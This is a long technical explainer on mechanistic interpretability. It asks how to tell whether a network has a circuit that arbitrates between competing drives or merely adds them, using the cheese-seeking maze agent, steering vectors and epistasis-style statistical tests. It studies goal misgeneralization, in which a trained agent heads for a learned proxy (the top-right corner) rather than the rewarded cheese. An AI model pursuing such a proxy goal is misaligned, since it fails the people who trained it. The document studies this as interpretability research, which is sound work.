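# How to tell a dedicated arbitration circuit from incidental interaction between competing drives in a neural network

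## What an arbitration circuit is and what can be mistaken for one

Neural networks often contain influences that push their output in incompatible directions. An arbitration circuit is a set of components that determines how much each influence counts, and that an experimenter can change without changing the influences themselves. A network without such a circuit may add the influences together, and the general-purpose components that process the sum may distort the result so that it looks like selection. Telling these two cases apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior.

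A simple case is a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. During training, the cheese always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the cheese lies elsewhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, but in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. An earlier blog post of the same title shows a maze in which the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and still left for the corner. The most informative mazes have a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, because the mouse can't move towards both at once.

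Each of the two pulls is a drive, an internal influence that pushes behaviour towards one kind of outcome and that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken separately from other influences. A maze with such a fork is a conflict input, meaning an input on which two drives favour incompatible outputs. Watching the mouse is not enough to tell which of two explanations for its behaviour there is right. Some part of the network may respond to the situation by turning one drive up or the other down. Alternatively, there may be no such part, and each drive may just add to the score of its own move, with the mouse making whichever move scores higher.

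### Activations, logits and interventions

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. These numbers, called activations, change with the input. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, which process an image region by region, and 3.5 million trained parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. Researchers call each grid a channel. Positions in a channel roughly match positions in the maze, so a high number at the upper left of the grid corresponds to something at the upper left of the maze.

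Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer, which is characterized by attention heads. At each position in a text, a head computes a score for every position it can look at, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. These weights make up the head's attention pattern. In both transformers and the maze network, many components add their results to a running total. Two drives therefore combine by addition by default, and a claim that more than addition is involved needs evidence.

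The final layer gives every available output a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. When two drives conflict, the useful quantity is the decision margin, m, the logit of the output that one drive favours minus the logit of the output that the other favours. Here, a positive m favours moving towards the cheese. If those two outputs were the only ones available, the probability of moving towards the cheese would be 1/(1 + e^(−m)), or 73% at a margin of 1 and 95% at a margin of 3.

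Researchers learn what a component does by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input. When the maze team zeroed channel 55, whose activations track the cheese's position, cheese-seeking weakened slightly. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input, such as a maze with the cheese in another place. If the mouse then heads for where the cheese was in that maze, the component was carrying information about the cheese's location.

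A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a network's activations to change its behaviour. The blog post explains it with a toy network that has only two activations, say (1, 3) when the maze contains cheese and (0, 2) when the same maze has none. The difference, (1, 1), is the "cheese vector", and subtracting it from later activations should make the network act more as if the cheese were absent. At the square where the team computed the vector, subtracting it gives exactly the no-cheese activations, because (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). However, the team computed it at the mouse's starting square and applied it all over the maze, where subtracting it is not guaranteed to give the no-cheese activations.

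All of these interventions can show that a component affects the outcome, but they show much less about how. Strengthening either a component that carries the corner drive or one that sets that drive's weight will send the mouse to the corner.

### What shard theory claims

The maze project grew out of shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022. Its central claim is that reinforcement learning may leave an agent with several "shards" rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an independent breakdown of the programme, describes shards as, roughly, sets of computations that become active in particular contexts and that helped to steer towards reward in the past. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby that has tasted juice now reaches for it, but only in situations like those in which it got juice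 before. In this report's terms, a shard is a drive whose strength depends on context.

The claim is plausible for the maze network, though the blog post warns against oversimplifying it. The researchers had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal and had dismissed other behaviour as exceptions, which they later called a mistake. In certain mazes the mouse reaches neither target. A margin between two moves therefore measures only the choice at a fork and leaves out whatever else the network has learned.

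Shard theory explains little about how drives combine. Its proponents speak of shards "bidding" for plans, but don't specify how much weight a bid carries or how bids combine into an action. An overview titled *Shard Theory* goes further and suggests that sophisticated shards may be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games with each other". This describes behaviour, and it could be accurate even if nothing in the network negotiates, just as describing two weights on a pair of scales as negotiating could correctly predict which way the scales tip. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues more broadly that the programme does not yet make enough concrete, formalized predictions about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Even if a network has several context-dependent drives, as the theory holds, whether anything selects among them would remain an open question.

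### Five hypotheses about the margin

Writing each alternative as a formula makes the question testable. Let a be the strength of the cheese drive, b the strength of the corner drive, and c the context (everything else about the input). With a = 3 and b = 2, plain addition gives a margin of a − b = 1, so the mouse goes to the cheese.

**Addition through a saturating curve.** Here m = g(a − b + k(c)), where k(c) is a push that the context adds for or against the cheese and g is a curve that rises steeply in the middle and flattens at the ends. Because of this flattening, called saturation, further input changes m less and less once m is near its limit. Two pushes in the same direction then have a smaller joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. A difference between the joint effect and that sum is called an interaction, and here the curve produces it even though nothing in the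 network weighs one drive against the other.

**Addition followed by normalization.** Many networks divide a layer's activations by their overall size. If the two drives write in perpendicular directions, and r is the size of everything else in the layer, then m = (a − b)/√(a² + b² + r²), up to a constant factor. Suppose the cheese drive is 3, the corner drive is 4 (for this example only), and r = 0. The divisor is 5, so the cheese drive contributes 0.6. Without the corner drive, the divisor falls to 3 and the cheese drive contributes 1. The drives interact here only through their shared divisor, but an experimenter could easily conclude that the corner drive had been suppressing the cheese drive.

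**Addition with compensation.** When an experimenter removes one component, others may offset part of the loss. The margin is then m = a − b + q(a, b), where q is the response of the rest of the network. With a = 3 and b = 2 as before, removing the cheese drive should lower the margin from 1 to −2. If a backup component supplies 2 of the missing 3, the margin falls only to 0, and the cheese drive looks a third as strong as it was. The drives look weaker but still add if the backup responds in proportion to the loss, whereas an interaction appears if its response also depends on the corner drive.

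All three describe incidental interaction, which general machinery produces without a mechanism for selecting between drives. The other two hypotheses include such a mechanism.

A **context gate** uses the context c to change how strongly other signals affect the output, rather than adding a signal of its own. In the simplest version, the output is m = w(c)a − (1 − w(c))b, where a and b are the signals from the two drives and the weight w(c) lies between 0 and 1. This form is restrictive because one drive can gain weight only if the other loses it. A real network might well adjust the two weights independently.

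In **selection by comparison**, the drives themselves determine the weights. In the extreme case, winner-takes-all, the drives suppress each other until only the stronger one is active, so the margin m equals a when a is larger and −b when b is larger. With a = 3 and b = 2, the margin is 3. Cutting the corner drive b to zero leaves the margin at 3, because b was already suppressed. Raising b to 3.5 changes the margin to −3.5.

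A context that gates the drives is easy to confuse with one that only adds a push. If the context sets w to 0.3, the margin is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, and the mouse goes to the corner. Under plain addition, a contextual push of −1.5 gives the same margin, 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the cheese drive then increases by 1, the margin under addition rises by the full 1, to 0.5, and the mouse goes to the cheese. Under the gate, the margin rises by only 0.3, to −0.2, and the mouse still goes to the corner. The hypotheses differ in how much the margin moves when a drive changes, and a record of which option won does not contain that.

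One of the maze project's own results is ambiguous in the same way. Turner reports a "top-right vector" that attracts the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes and combines with the cheese vector. The top-right vector may add to the corner drive or change the weight that drive receives, and the two vectors could work together in either case.

Testing for an interaction between the two drives is a poor way to look for a gate, because when the context is fixed, the gate formula is a weighted sum of a and b with no interaction between them. An investigator who varied only the two drives would miss a context gate, but would find an interaction in a network that had only a saturating curve. The five hypotheses are also not mutually exclusive, since a real network could gate its drives and then normalize the result.

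### Why a winner and a gate are weak evidence

Every one of these formulas produces a winner. Some logit is always the highest, even in an untrained network with random weights, so a firm choice on a conflict input is not evidence of a mechanism for choosing. A choice that changes sensibly with the situation isn't evidence of one either. If the corner drive stays at 2 while the cheese drive is 4 close to the cheese and 1 far from it, the mouse will take nearby cheese and leave distant cheese, and the only operation involved is subtraction. Mini and colleagues found that a few distances in the maze help to predict where the mouse goes, and took this as evidence that the network pursues context-dependent goals. That inference seems right, but drives whose strength varies with distance would produce the same pattern without an arbitration circuit.

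Finding a gate that depends on the input is not enough to identify an arbitration circuit, because practically every modern network has such gates. A ReLU, one of the most common units, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the input switches it on or off. Attention patterns are weights that the network recomputes for every text. Even a switch that responds to the right comparison may not be part of an arbitration circuit. Suppose one ReLU receives a − b and another receives b − a, where a and b are the strengths of the cheese and corner drives. The first is active only when the cheese drive is stronger and the second only when the corner drive is, so an investigator who recorded from them would probably report a pair of comparators. But if the network subtracts the second output from the first, the result is exactly a − b for all values of a and b, so the pair only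 performs subtraction. If the network instead uses just the first ReLU and adds b to its output, the result is the larger of the two drives, which is a real comparison. Whether a ReLU is part of a comparison therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses its output.

Stronger evidence would have to show what a component does to the drives. One candidate is a component that reweights them. Changing it would change how much a given increase in the cheese drive moves the margin, even if the drive itself, measured earlier in the network, stayed the same. Saturation and normalization can also change how much a drive counts, but they act on both drives through a common curve or divisor, whereas a reweighting component has to shift the balance between them.

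Another candidate is a site that acts across tasks. If the component that weighs cheese against corner also weighed other pairs of drives, that would suggest a general mechanism rather than a quirk of one maze. But acting across tasks is not enough, because the final layer affects every decision a network makes. The site would also need an effect specific to inputs that put drives in conflict.

The remaining candidate is an edit that changes which drive wins but leaves both drives intact. After such an edit, the mouse would take the other path at the fork, but it would still find the cheese in a maze without a fork and head for the corner in a maze without cheese. This is probably the most persuasive of the three to watch, but it is easy to imitate. Adding a constant to the logit of one move at the fork also reverses the choice and leaves both drives intact. In the worked example, a constant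 of −1.5 was enough, so an edit of this kind should be accompanied by a measurement of how much the margin still changes when each drive changes.

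## Setting up a conflict between two drives that can be moved separately

Measuring how far the margin moves when each drive changes requires inputs that put the drives in conflict and, for each drive, an intervention that doesn't affect the other. Without both, later tests are hard to interpret, because a poorly targeted intervention can produce the same numbers as a gate. The maze agent is a well-documented example of this setup, though some of the steps only partly worked.

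### Conflict inputs and matched inputs

The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The decision square is where those paths diverge. Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

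A conflict maze also needs matched versions without the conflict. Taking the cheese out of the same maze leaves the corner drive unopposed, and moving the cheese onto the route to the corner makes both drives favour the same move. An unrelated maze without a fork is a worse comparison because its walls and distances differ too. No maze can show the cheese drive acting alone, because every maze has a top-right corner.

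Even a careful edit can have unintended effects. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar cheese task, describes maze edits that leave the cheese in place but may change whether the mouse can reach it. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allow a cleaner edit, because replacing one object with another leaves every wall and distance unchanged. These mazes contain a goal object and sometimes a distractor that carries no reward, with 12 possible combinations of colour and shape.

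A harder problem is that conflict may be new to the network. The maze agent trained only with cheese near the corner, so it had almost no experience of forks where the two targets lay far apart. A component that becomes active at such a fork might be responding to unfamiliarity rather than to the conflict. One remedy would be to train several agents, each exposed to a different amount of conflict during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a way of placing the cheese that could create this variation. The cheese goes to a random position with probability α and to a fixed corner otherwise.

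### When the mouse chose the cheese

Mini and colleagues tested 11 features of the maze as predictors of whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Six features, each used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". Several of the six were nearly duplicates, which can make coefficients change sign arbitrarily, so the team repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the features whose coefficients had stable signs.

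Three survived:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse reached the cheese less often as each of these three features increased. Together, the three predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all six features. Removing the first reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while removing either of the others reduced it only to about 82%.

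An earlier analysis had kept a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner region, whose coefficient puzzled Mini and colleagues. On its own, this feature predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and they came to regard it as a statistical artifact. The evidence for the third feature is also fairly weak. It didn't improve some regressions on a second dataset. When the team fitted the same three features to 13 networks with different training regions, its coefficient was zero for three networks and slightly positive for one. The other two features had negative coefficients in all 13.

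These results show when the cheese tends to win, but not whether a stronger drive or a greater weight is responsible. This logistic regression can't separate the two because it adds the features together and has no terms that multiply one feature by another.

Step distance could also lower the success rate without changing the choice at the fork, because the network samples each move from its probabilities and a longer path gives the mouse more chances to stray. The team partly addresses this with a pair of mazes in which the path to the cheese differs in length but the relevant straight-line distances are the same. At the fork, the network is far less likely to take the path to the cheese in the maze where that path is longer.

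### Measuring the margin

The decision margin avoids the problem of straying because it concerns a single move at a single square. It is the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' total probabilities. Totals are needed because the maze network has 15 outputs for only five actions. Three outputs mean "right" and one means "up". Suppose that each "right" output has a logit of 1 and the "up" output has a logit of 1.5. The "up" output has the highest single logit, but the three "right" outputs together are equivalent to one logit of 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1, so the margin favours "right" by about 0.6.

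Probabilities are a poor measure of a drive's effect because the same push changes them by different amounts depending on where the margin starts. If the cheese and corner moves are the only ones available, raising the margin by 1 takes the probability of the cheese move from 50% to 73% when the margin starts at 0, but only from 95% to 98% when it starts at 3. An investigator who compared percentages would wrongly conclude that something had weakened the push in the second case.

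The margin can also mislead when the network gives most of its probability to a third move, such as turning back, because it then compares two options that the network was unlikely to take. Every margin should therefore be reported with the total probability of the two moves.

### Editing the cheese-tracking channels

The third step is to find an intervention for each drive. For the cheese drive, the maze team picked out 11 of the 128 channels, including channel 55, whose activations visibly tracked the cheese's position in the maze.

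To test the channels, Mini and colleagues patched in activations from a different maze. When the cheese lay elsewhere in that maze, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese lay in the same place, it changed in 11%. These percentages are flip rates, the share of cases in which an intervention changes the network's top answer. The gap is good evidence that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location. But if they carried only location, the second figure should have been close to zero.

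A broader measurement was less clear. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement activations came from a random maze and by 0.88% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The team would have expected a stronger result if its hypothesis were entirely accurate. Averaging over all squares may hide large changes at a few forks, but the 0.88% change suggests that replacing these channels also disturbs something besides the cheese drive.

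The team could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. Channel 55 normally reaches about 0.6 at the cheese, and setting it to 5.5 somewhere else often sent the mouse there. The team measured this effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all moves on the direct route to the target. In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 for an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for smaller edits to all 11 channels. Moving real cheese to the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, and editing the 11 channels changes only part of the cheese drive.

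Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Competition between the corner drive and the edited target would explain this, but so would a mechanism that gives less weight to distant targets.

### Location or motivation

A reader of the post by Mini and colleagues objected that channel 55 might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the real cheese should change that belief, and so would moving the channel's high activation. Moving the activation would then send the mouse somewhere new by giving the network the wrong location, without changing how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese.

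The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target that tracks the cheese, so a channel that supplies the target is part of the motivation. On this view, any motivation eventually reduces to operations that don't look motivational on their own. The team also replied that channels that all encode the cheese's location, such as 42 and 88, seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

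The first reply is reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't help find an arbitration circuit. Finding one requires changing the strength of the cheese drive, and editing the location mostly changes which move the drive promotes. The second reply is more relevant because it would tie particular channels to particular conditions, but the team also said it did not yet understand how the rest of the network used these channels.

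If an edit changes only the strength of the drive, an investigator should still be able to read the cheese's correct location from later activations, and the edit should weaken or strengthen the approach to the cheese wherever it is. If an edit changes the represented location, the location read from later activations should change too. The maze team did not run this comparison.

### The cheese and top-right vectors

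The cheese vector at first looked like a way to change the strength of the drive. Over 100 mazes, subtracting it lowered the median probability of the cheese move at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. If only two moves were available, the margin would fall from about 1.45 to −3.5. As a control, the team added random numbers of similar size to the same layer, which made the policy somewhat incoherent. The cheese vector's effect was more orderly, so it did not come just from disturbing the activations.

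Other results suggest that subtracting the vector works by hiding the cheese from the network. In some mazes the network behaved as it did with the cheese removed, though in at least one it did not. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. A vector for cheese-seeking in general should not depend on the cheese's position.

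Hiding the cheese still switches the cheese drive off, which may be enough for a first test. But a gate could also use the cheese's presence as context when it weights the drives. Suppose that the cheese drive is 3, the corner drive is 2, and the gate gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The margin is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. Removing the cheese drive without changing the weights would lower the margin to −0.8. If hiding the cheese also lowers the cheese drive's weight to 0.3, the corner drive's weight rises to 0.7 and the margin falls to −1.4. The investigator would then attribute the whole change of 2.4 to the cheese drive, although 0.6 of it came from the gate.

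Turner's colleague Peli Grietzer had observed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner. To make a vector for the corner drive, Turner ran the network on a maze with such a path and on the original maze, with the mouse at the starting square and the cheese in the same place in both. The top-right vector is the activations from the maze with the path minus those from the original. A vector from one maze often worked in another, but one from a small maze could fail in a larger one, and in one such case it attracted the mouse to the centre.

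The vector's size also matters, but a larger vector doesn't consistently strengthen the corner drive, at least over the range tested. In one maze, half the vector had minor effects, and the full vector strongly attracted the mouse to the corner. Ten times the vector left most of the policy unaffected, and 20 times made the mouse much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. An investigator should therefore try several sizes and keep only those at which the network still behaves normally on the matched inputs without a conflict.

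Neither vector worked in reverse. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Saturation could explain this, since a stronger signal may have no effect if the network already registers the cheese fully. A limit on the final probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because a median of 0.81 left room for an increase in many mazes. Any saturation would probably have to occur earlier in the network.

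The failed reversals have other possible explanations. The top-right vector represents the difference an extra corridor makes, so subtracting it from a maze without that corridor may take away something that was never there. A ReLU could also block a change in one direction by staying at zero. Turner reported them as a puzzle, and no published work on this network has resolved it.

### What additive effects can show

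When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn to the top-right corner. Turner called the effects "roughly additive", and the team was surprised that the vectors didn't interfere.

This fits a network that sums its drives, but it also fits a gate held at one setting, because such a gate computes a weighted sum. The table below shows the change in the margin under each hypothesis, starting from a cheese drive of 3 and a corner drive of 2. The cheese drive has weight w and the corner drive has weight 1 − w.

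| Intervention | Plain addition | Gate at w = 0.6 | Gate at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheese drive | −3 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Raise the corner drive from 2 to 3 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Do both | −4 | −2.2 | −1.6 |

In every column, the joint change equals the sum of the separate changes. To detect the gate, an investigator would have to repeat both interventions in a second context and compare the sizes of their effects.

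A well-measured finding of additivity would count against strong winner-takes-all selection. Under such selection, with the same starting drives, raising the corner drive to 2.5 changes nothing, because the cheese drive is still stronger. Removing the cheese drive lowers the margin by 5, from 3 to −2. Doing both lowers it by 5.5, which is 0.5 more than the sum of the separate changes.

The published evidence is too coarse to detect that kind of difference. It consists mainly of maps whose arrows show the network's preferred direction at each square, rather than margins at the decision square for each combination of vectors. In one of Turner's mazes, most of the top-right vector's effect fell in the upper-right quarter. If the cheese vector mostly affects squares near the cheese, both effects could appear on a map without overlapping at any square. Both interventions also push the mouse away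 from the cheese, so if one has already brought the probability of the cheese move close to zero at a fork, the other can't lower it much further.

### Later work on shard-like agents

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many of its channels have a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go left", and the mouse takes whichever path receives the larger total push. A commenter pointed out that this resembles shard theory, in which several drives feed into one decision.

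The network could still have a gate before the final sum. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that the direction channels lead to the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right block, but often point along the route to the corner when it is elsewhere. The same channel can serve either drive, so the network may make much of the choice before it adds up the pushes. An investigator looking for arbitration in this agent would do better to start before the last convolutional layer.

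Interventions that move one drive without the others may be harder to find in agents with more goals. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, that had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. In a test maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any key or the gem, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Some first-layer channels each responded to a particular object, but later convolutional layers used the same channels for all the objects, at different levels of activation.

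Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials. This has a large effect on which drive wins, but it doesn't strengthen one drive while leaving the others unchanged. The same work proposes that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit, a mechanism it calls "spatial gating". Setting those activations to zero in three arms of the maze sent the agent to the remaining arm every time, and editing a set of 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. This is fairly strong causal evidence that these activations affect where the agent goes. It is unclear whether they act as a gate in the stricter sense, because the edit may only remove the signal that attracts the agent to a place, without changing how much another signal influences it.

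In other agents, there may be no usable direction in the activations. *Searching for Goals* examined a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the network's activations, predicted the agent's likely goals accurately. But probes trained on the raw input did equally well, since the situation often makes the next sensible goal obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not change what the agent pursued. Anyone who uses a probe to look for a drive should therefore also train one on the raw input and compare the two.

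Changing the agent's parameters worked better. The experimenters trained copies of the agent on altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transferred the parameters that had changed most back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 parameters was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new task. *Searching for Goals* suggests that this may change the relative strength of shards. If so, the transfer would come closer to strengthening a drive than moving a cheese signal does, because the agent's view of the game stays the same. But the transferred parameters could equally change how much weight an existing drive receives, and the experiment did not measure these two effects separately.

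## Testing whether saturation explains the interaction

Once an investigator can change each drive separately, the next step is to apply the two interventions one at a time and then together, and to look for an interaction. Saturation is the first explanation to check, because it affects every measurement in probabilities to some degree. Geneticists have faced the same problem since R. A. Fisher described it about a century ago, and several of their methods also work for networks.

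### The same pushes on two scales

Let y00 be the output with neither intervention, y10 and y01 the outputs with one of them, and y11 the output with both. The interaction is

I = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, write the same quantity as (y11 − y10) − (y01 − y00), which is the effect of one change when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent.

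The table below shows two interventions that each add 2 to a logit, from baselines of −1 and then −3. In this example, there are only two possible outputs and the second output's logit is fixed at zero, so the logit shown is also the decision margin.

| Interventions | Logit | Probability | Logit, lower baseline | Probability, lower baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0.269 | −3 | 0.047 |
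| First only | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Interaction I | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The pushes add exactly in logits. In probability, their combined effect seems smaller than the sum of their separate effects at the higher baseline and larger at the lower one. Both differences arise because the curve that converts logits to probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. They would cancel in an average over equal numbers of the two kinds of input, so even an average interaction of zero in probability is weak evidence about whether the pushes interact.

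Poelwijk and colleagues insist on defining independence before measuring departures from it. For two proteins that bind to each other, physics provides the definition, because the effects of independent mutations on the free energy of binding add. Many other traits have no natural scale on which independent effects add. In a network, logits are a good default, since components add their results to a running total and the final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum. This argument is strongest for components close to the output, because the effect of an earlier intervention passes through many later units, any of which may distort it nonlinearly before it reaches the logits.

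Even the decision margin can be nonlinear. In the earlier example, the maze agent's three "right" outputs were together equivalent to a single logit of 2.10. Adding 2 to just one of the three raises the pooled value to 3.24, and adding 2 more to the same output raises it to 5.04. The first addition raises the pooled value by 1.14 and the second by 1.80, an interaction of 0.66, although the underlying logit rose by 2 each time. Recording the individual logits as well as the margin would show that the interaction comes from pooling the outputs.

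Pharmacologists face a similar problem when testing whether two drugs have a larger combined effect than expected. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using logits for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. This seems sensible for networks too, provided the investigator picks the main scale before seeing the results.

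### Removable interactions and reversed signs

An interaction is removable if some monotone change of scale makes it zero. A monotone change may stretch or compress the distances between values, but it either keeps their order or reverses it completely.

Large interactions can be removable. If the margin is 0 with neither intervention, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 10 with both, the interaction is 7. A curve that turns 10 into 3 and leaves the other values unchanged keeps the order and reduces the interaction to zero. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology, in which two experimental conditions have additive effects on the strength of a memory but interact in the probability of recalling it. Psychologists rarely know the curve that relates memory strength to recall probability, so they can't tell from recall alone whether memory strength changed by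 different amounts.

No monotone change of scale can remove an interaction in which an effect reverses sign. Suppose that strengthening the cheese drive raises the margin from 0 to 1 in one context and lowers it from 3 to 2 in another. Any increasing curve keeps 1 above 0 and 2 below 3, and a decreasing curve flips both signs, so the two effects stay opposite. If the effects of drive and context were additive, strengthening the drive would change the margin by the same amount in both contexts.

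According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a monotone transformation can remove an interaction if the lines in its plot don't cross. But whether they cross can depend on which variable is on the horizontal axis. In the example above, with the cheese drive on the horizontal axis, one line rises from 0 to 1 and the other falls from 3 to 2, so they don't cross. With context on that axis, one line runs from 0 to 3 and the other from 1 to 2, so they do. Checking the sign of each effect directly is safer.

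Most gates would not reverse the sign of a drive's effect. Under the gate m = wa − (1 − w)b from the first section, raising the cheese drive by 1 raises the margin by 0.6 when w = 0.6 and by 0.3 when w = 0.3. With a cheese drive of 3 and a corner drive of 2, the interaction is −0.3, and a change of scale could remove it even though this network does reweight its drives. A sign reversal is therefore strong evidence against a shared monotone curve, but failing to find one is weak evidence against a gate.

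### Global and specific epistasis

Geneticists call it epistasis when a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. In global epistasis, mutations add to a hidden trait, such as the energy that holds a protein in its folded shape, and a curve converts that trait into the measured outcome. In specific epistasis, a mutation's effect at one site depends directly on another site, often because the two touch in the folded protein. Drives that add before saturating are like global epistasis, and a gate is like specific epistasis.

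Global epistasis can produce patterns that look like specific interactions among mutations. One experiment measured all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate a red fluorescent protein from a blue one. Only a narrow passage of working intermediates connected the two colours, and the experimenters attributed it to interactions among the mutations. In *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2025) built a model in which mutations only add to a single trait, positive for blue and negative for red, much like a decision margin. When a steep curve converted that trait into function, similar passages appeared with high probability. They accept that specific epistasis exists in proteins, but the passage alone no longer counts as evidence of it.

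A test that uses only the order of the results doesn't require knowing the curve. *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025) uses the fact that a rising curve never changes which of two values is larger. If mutations add to one hidden trait, they must rank in the same order whichever other mutation is already present. A change in the order beyond what noise would cause suggests specific epistasis.

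This reasoning can also expose a gate between two drives that never reverses a sign. For example, an investigator could start with a cheese drive of 3 and a corner drive of 2, and compare removing the cheese drive with doubling the corner drive. If the drives add, the first intervention lowers the sum by 3 and the second by 2, so removing the cheese drive lowers the margin more in every context, whatever the curve. Under a gate with w = 0.6, the reductions are 1.8 and 0.8. With w = 0.3 they are 0.9 and 1.4, so doubling the corner drive now has the larger effect. The interventions need to be of comparable strength. If the investigator raised the corner drive only to 3, its reductions would be 0.4 and 0.7, and removing the cheese drive would have the larger effect in both contexts.

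Order is also unreliable where the curve is flat, because the differences there are smaller than the noise. In simulations by Carlson and colleagues, mutations added to an already badly damaged protein ranked almost at random. For small effects, they estimate that a specific interaction will probably change the order of two mutations if it exceeds the difference between the mutations' own effects plus the noise divided by the slope of the curve. With a difference of 0.3 and noise of 0.05, the threshold is 0.35 where the slope is 1 and 0.8 where it is 0.1.

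Their method simulates repeated measurements to find which changes of order exceed chance. In three large mutation experiments, it identified known points of contact in proteins about as accurately as more complicated methods. A network without random components always gives the same output for the same input, so the noise would come mainly from differences between inputs. Resampling the inputs would therefore serve the same purpose as simulating repeated measurements.

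### The low-rank test

With four or more interventions, the sizes of the interactions provide a further check. Let x be the sum of all the pushes on the margin before the curve g, and let two interventions add small amounts s_i and s_j to x. For a small push s, the curve gives approximately

g(x + s) ≈ g(x) + g′s + ½g″s²

where g′ is the slope at x and g″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Putting this into the formula for I cancels everything except ½g″[(s_i + s_j)² − s_i² − s_j²], so

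I_ij ≈ g″ · s_i · s_j

*Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems* (Russo, Husain and Murugan, 2024) gives the same result for mutations. A single number, the curvature, sets the scale of every pairwise interaction. A table of products like this has rank 1, meaning each row is a multiple of every other row.

For four interventions with effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a curvature of −0.1, the interactions include I12 = −0.2, I34 = −1.2, I13 = −0.3 and I24 = −0.8. The products I12·I34, I13·I24 and I14·I23 are all 0.24. If interventions 1 and 2 also had a specific interaction of −0.5, I12 would be −0.7 and I12·I34 would rise to 0.84, while the other two products would stay at 0.24. *Physical constraints on epistasis* (Husain and Murugan, 2019) describes specific interactions between sites in physical contact in the same way, as a few extra terms added to a rank-1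 table.

A gate can pass part of this test. The gate formula is equivalent to m = w(a + b) − b. Let interventions 1 and 2 lower w by 0.1 and 0.2, and let interventions 3 and 4 raise the cheese drive by 1 and 2. Then I13 = −0.1, I24 = −0.4, and both I14 and I23 are −0.2, so I13·I24 and I14·I23 both equal 0.04. But I12·I34 is zero, because the two changes to the weight have additive effects on m, as do the two changes to the cheese drive. An investigator who paired only contexts with drives would miss this difference and mistake the gate for a curve.

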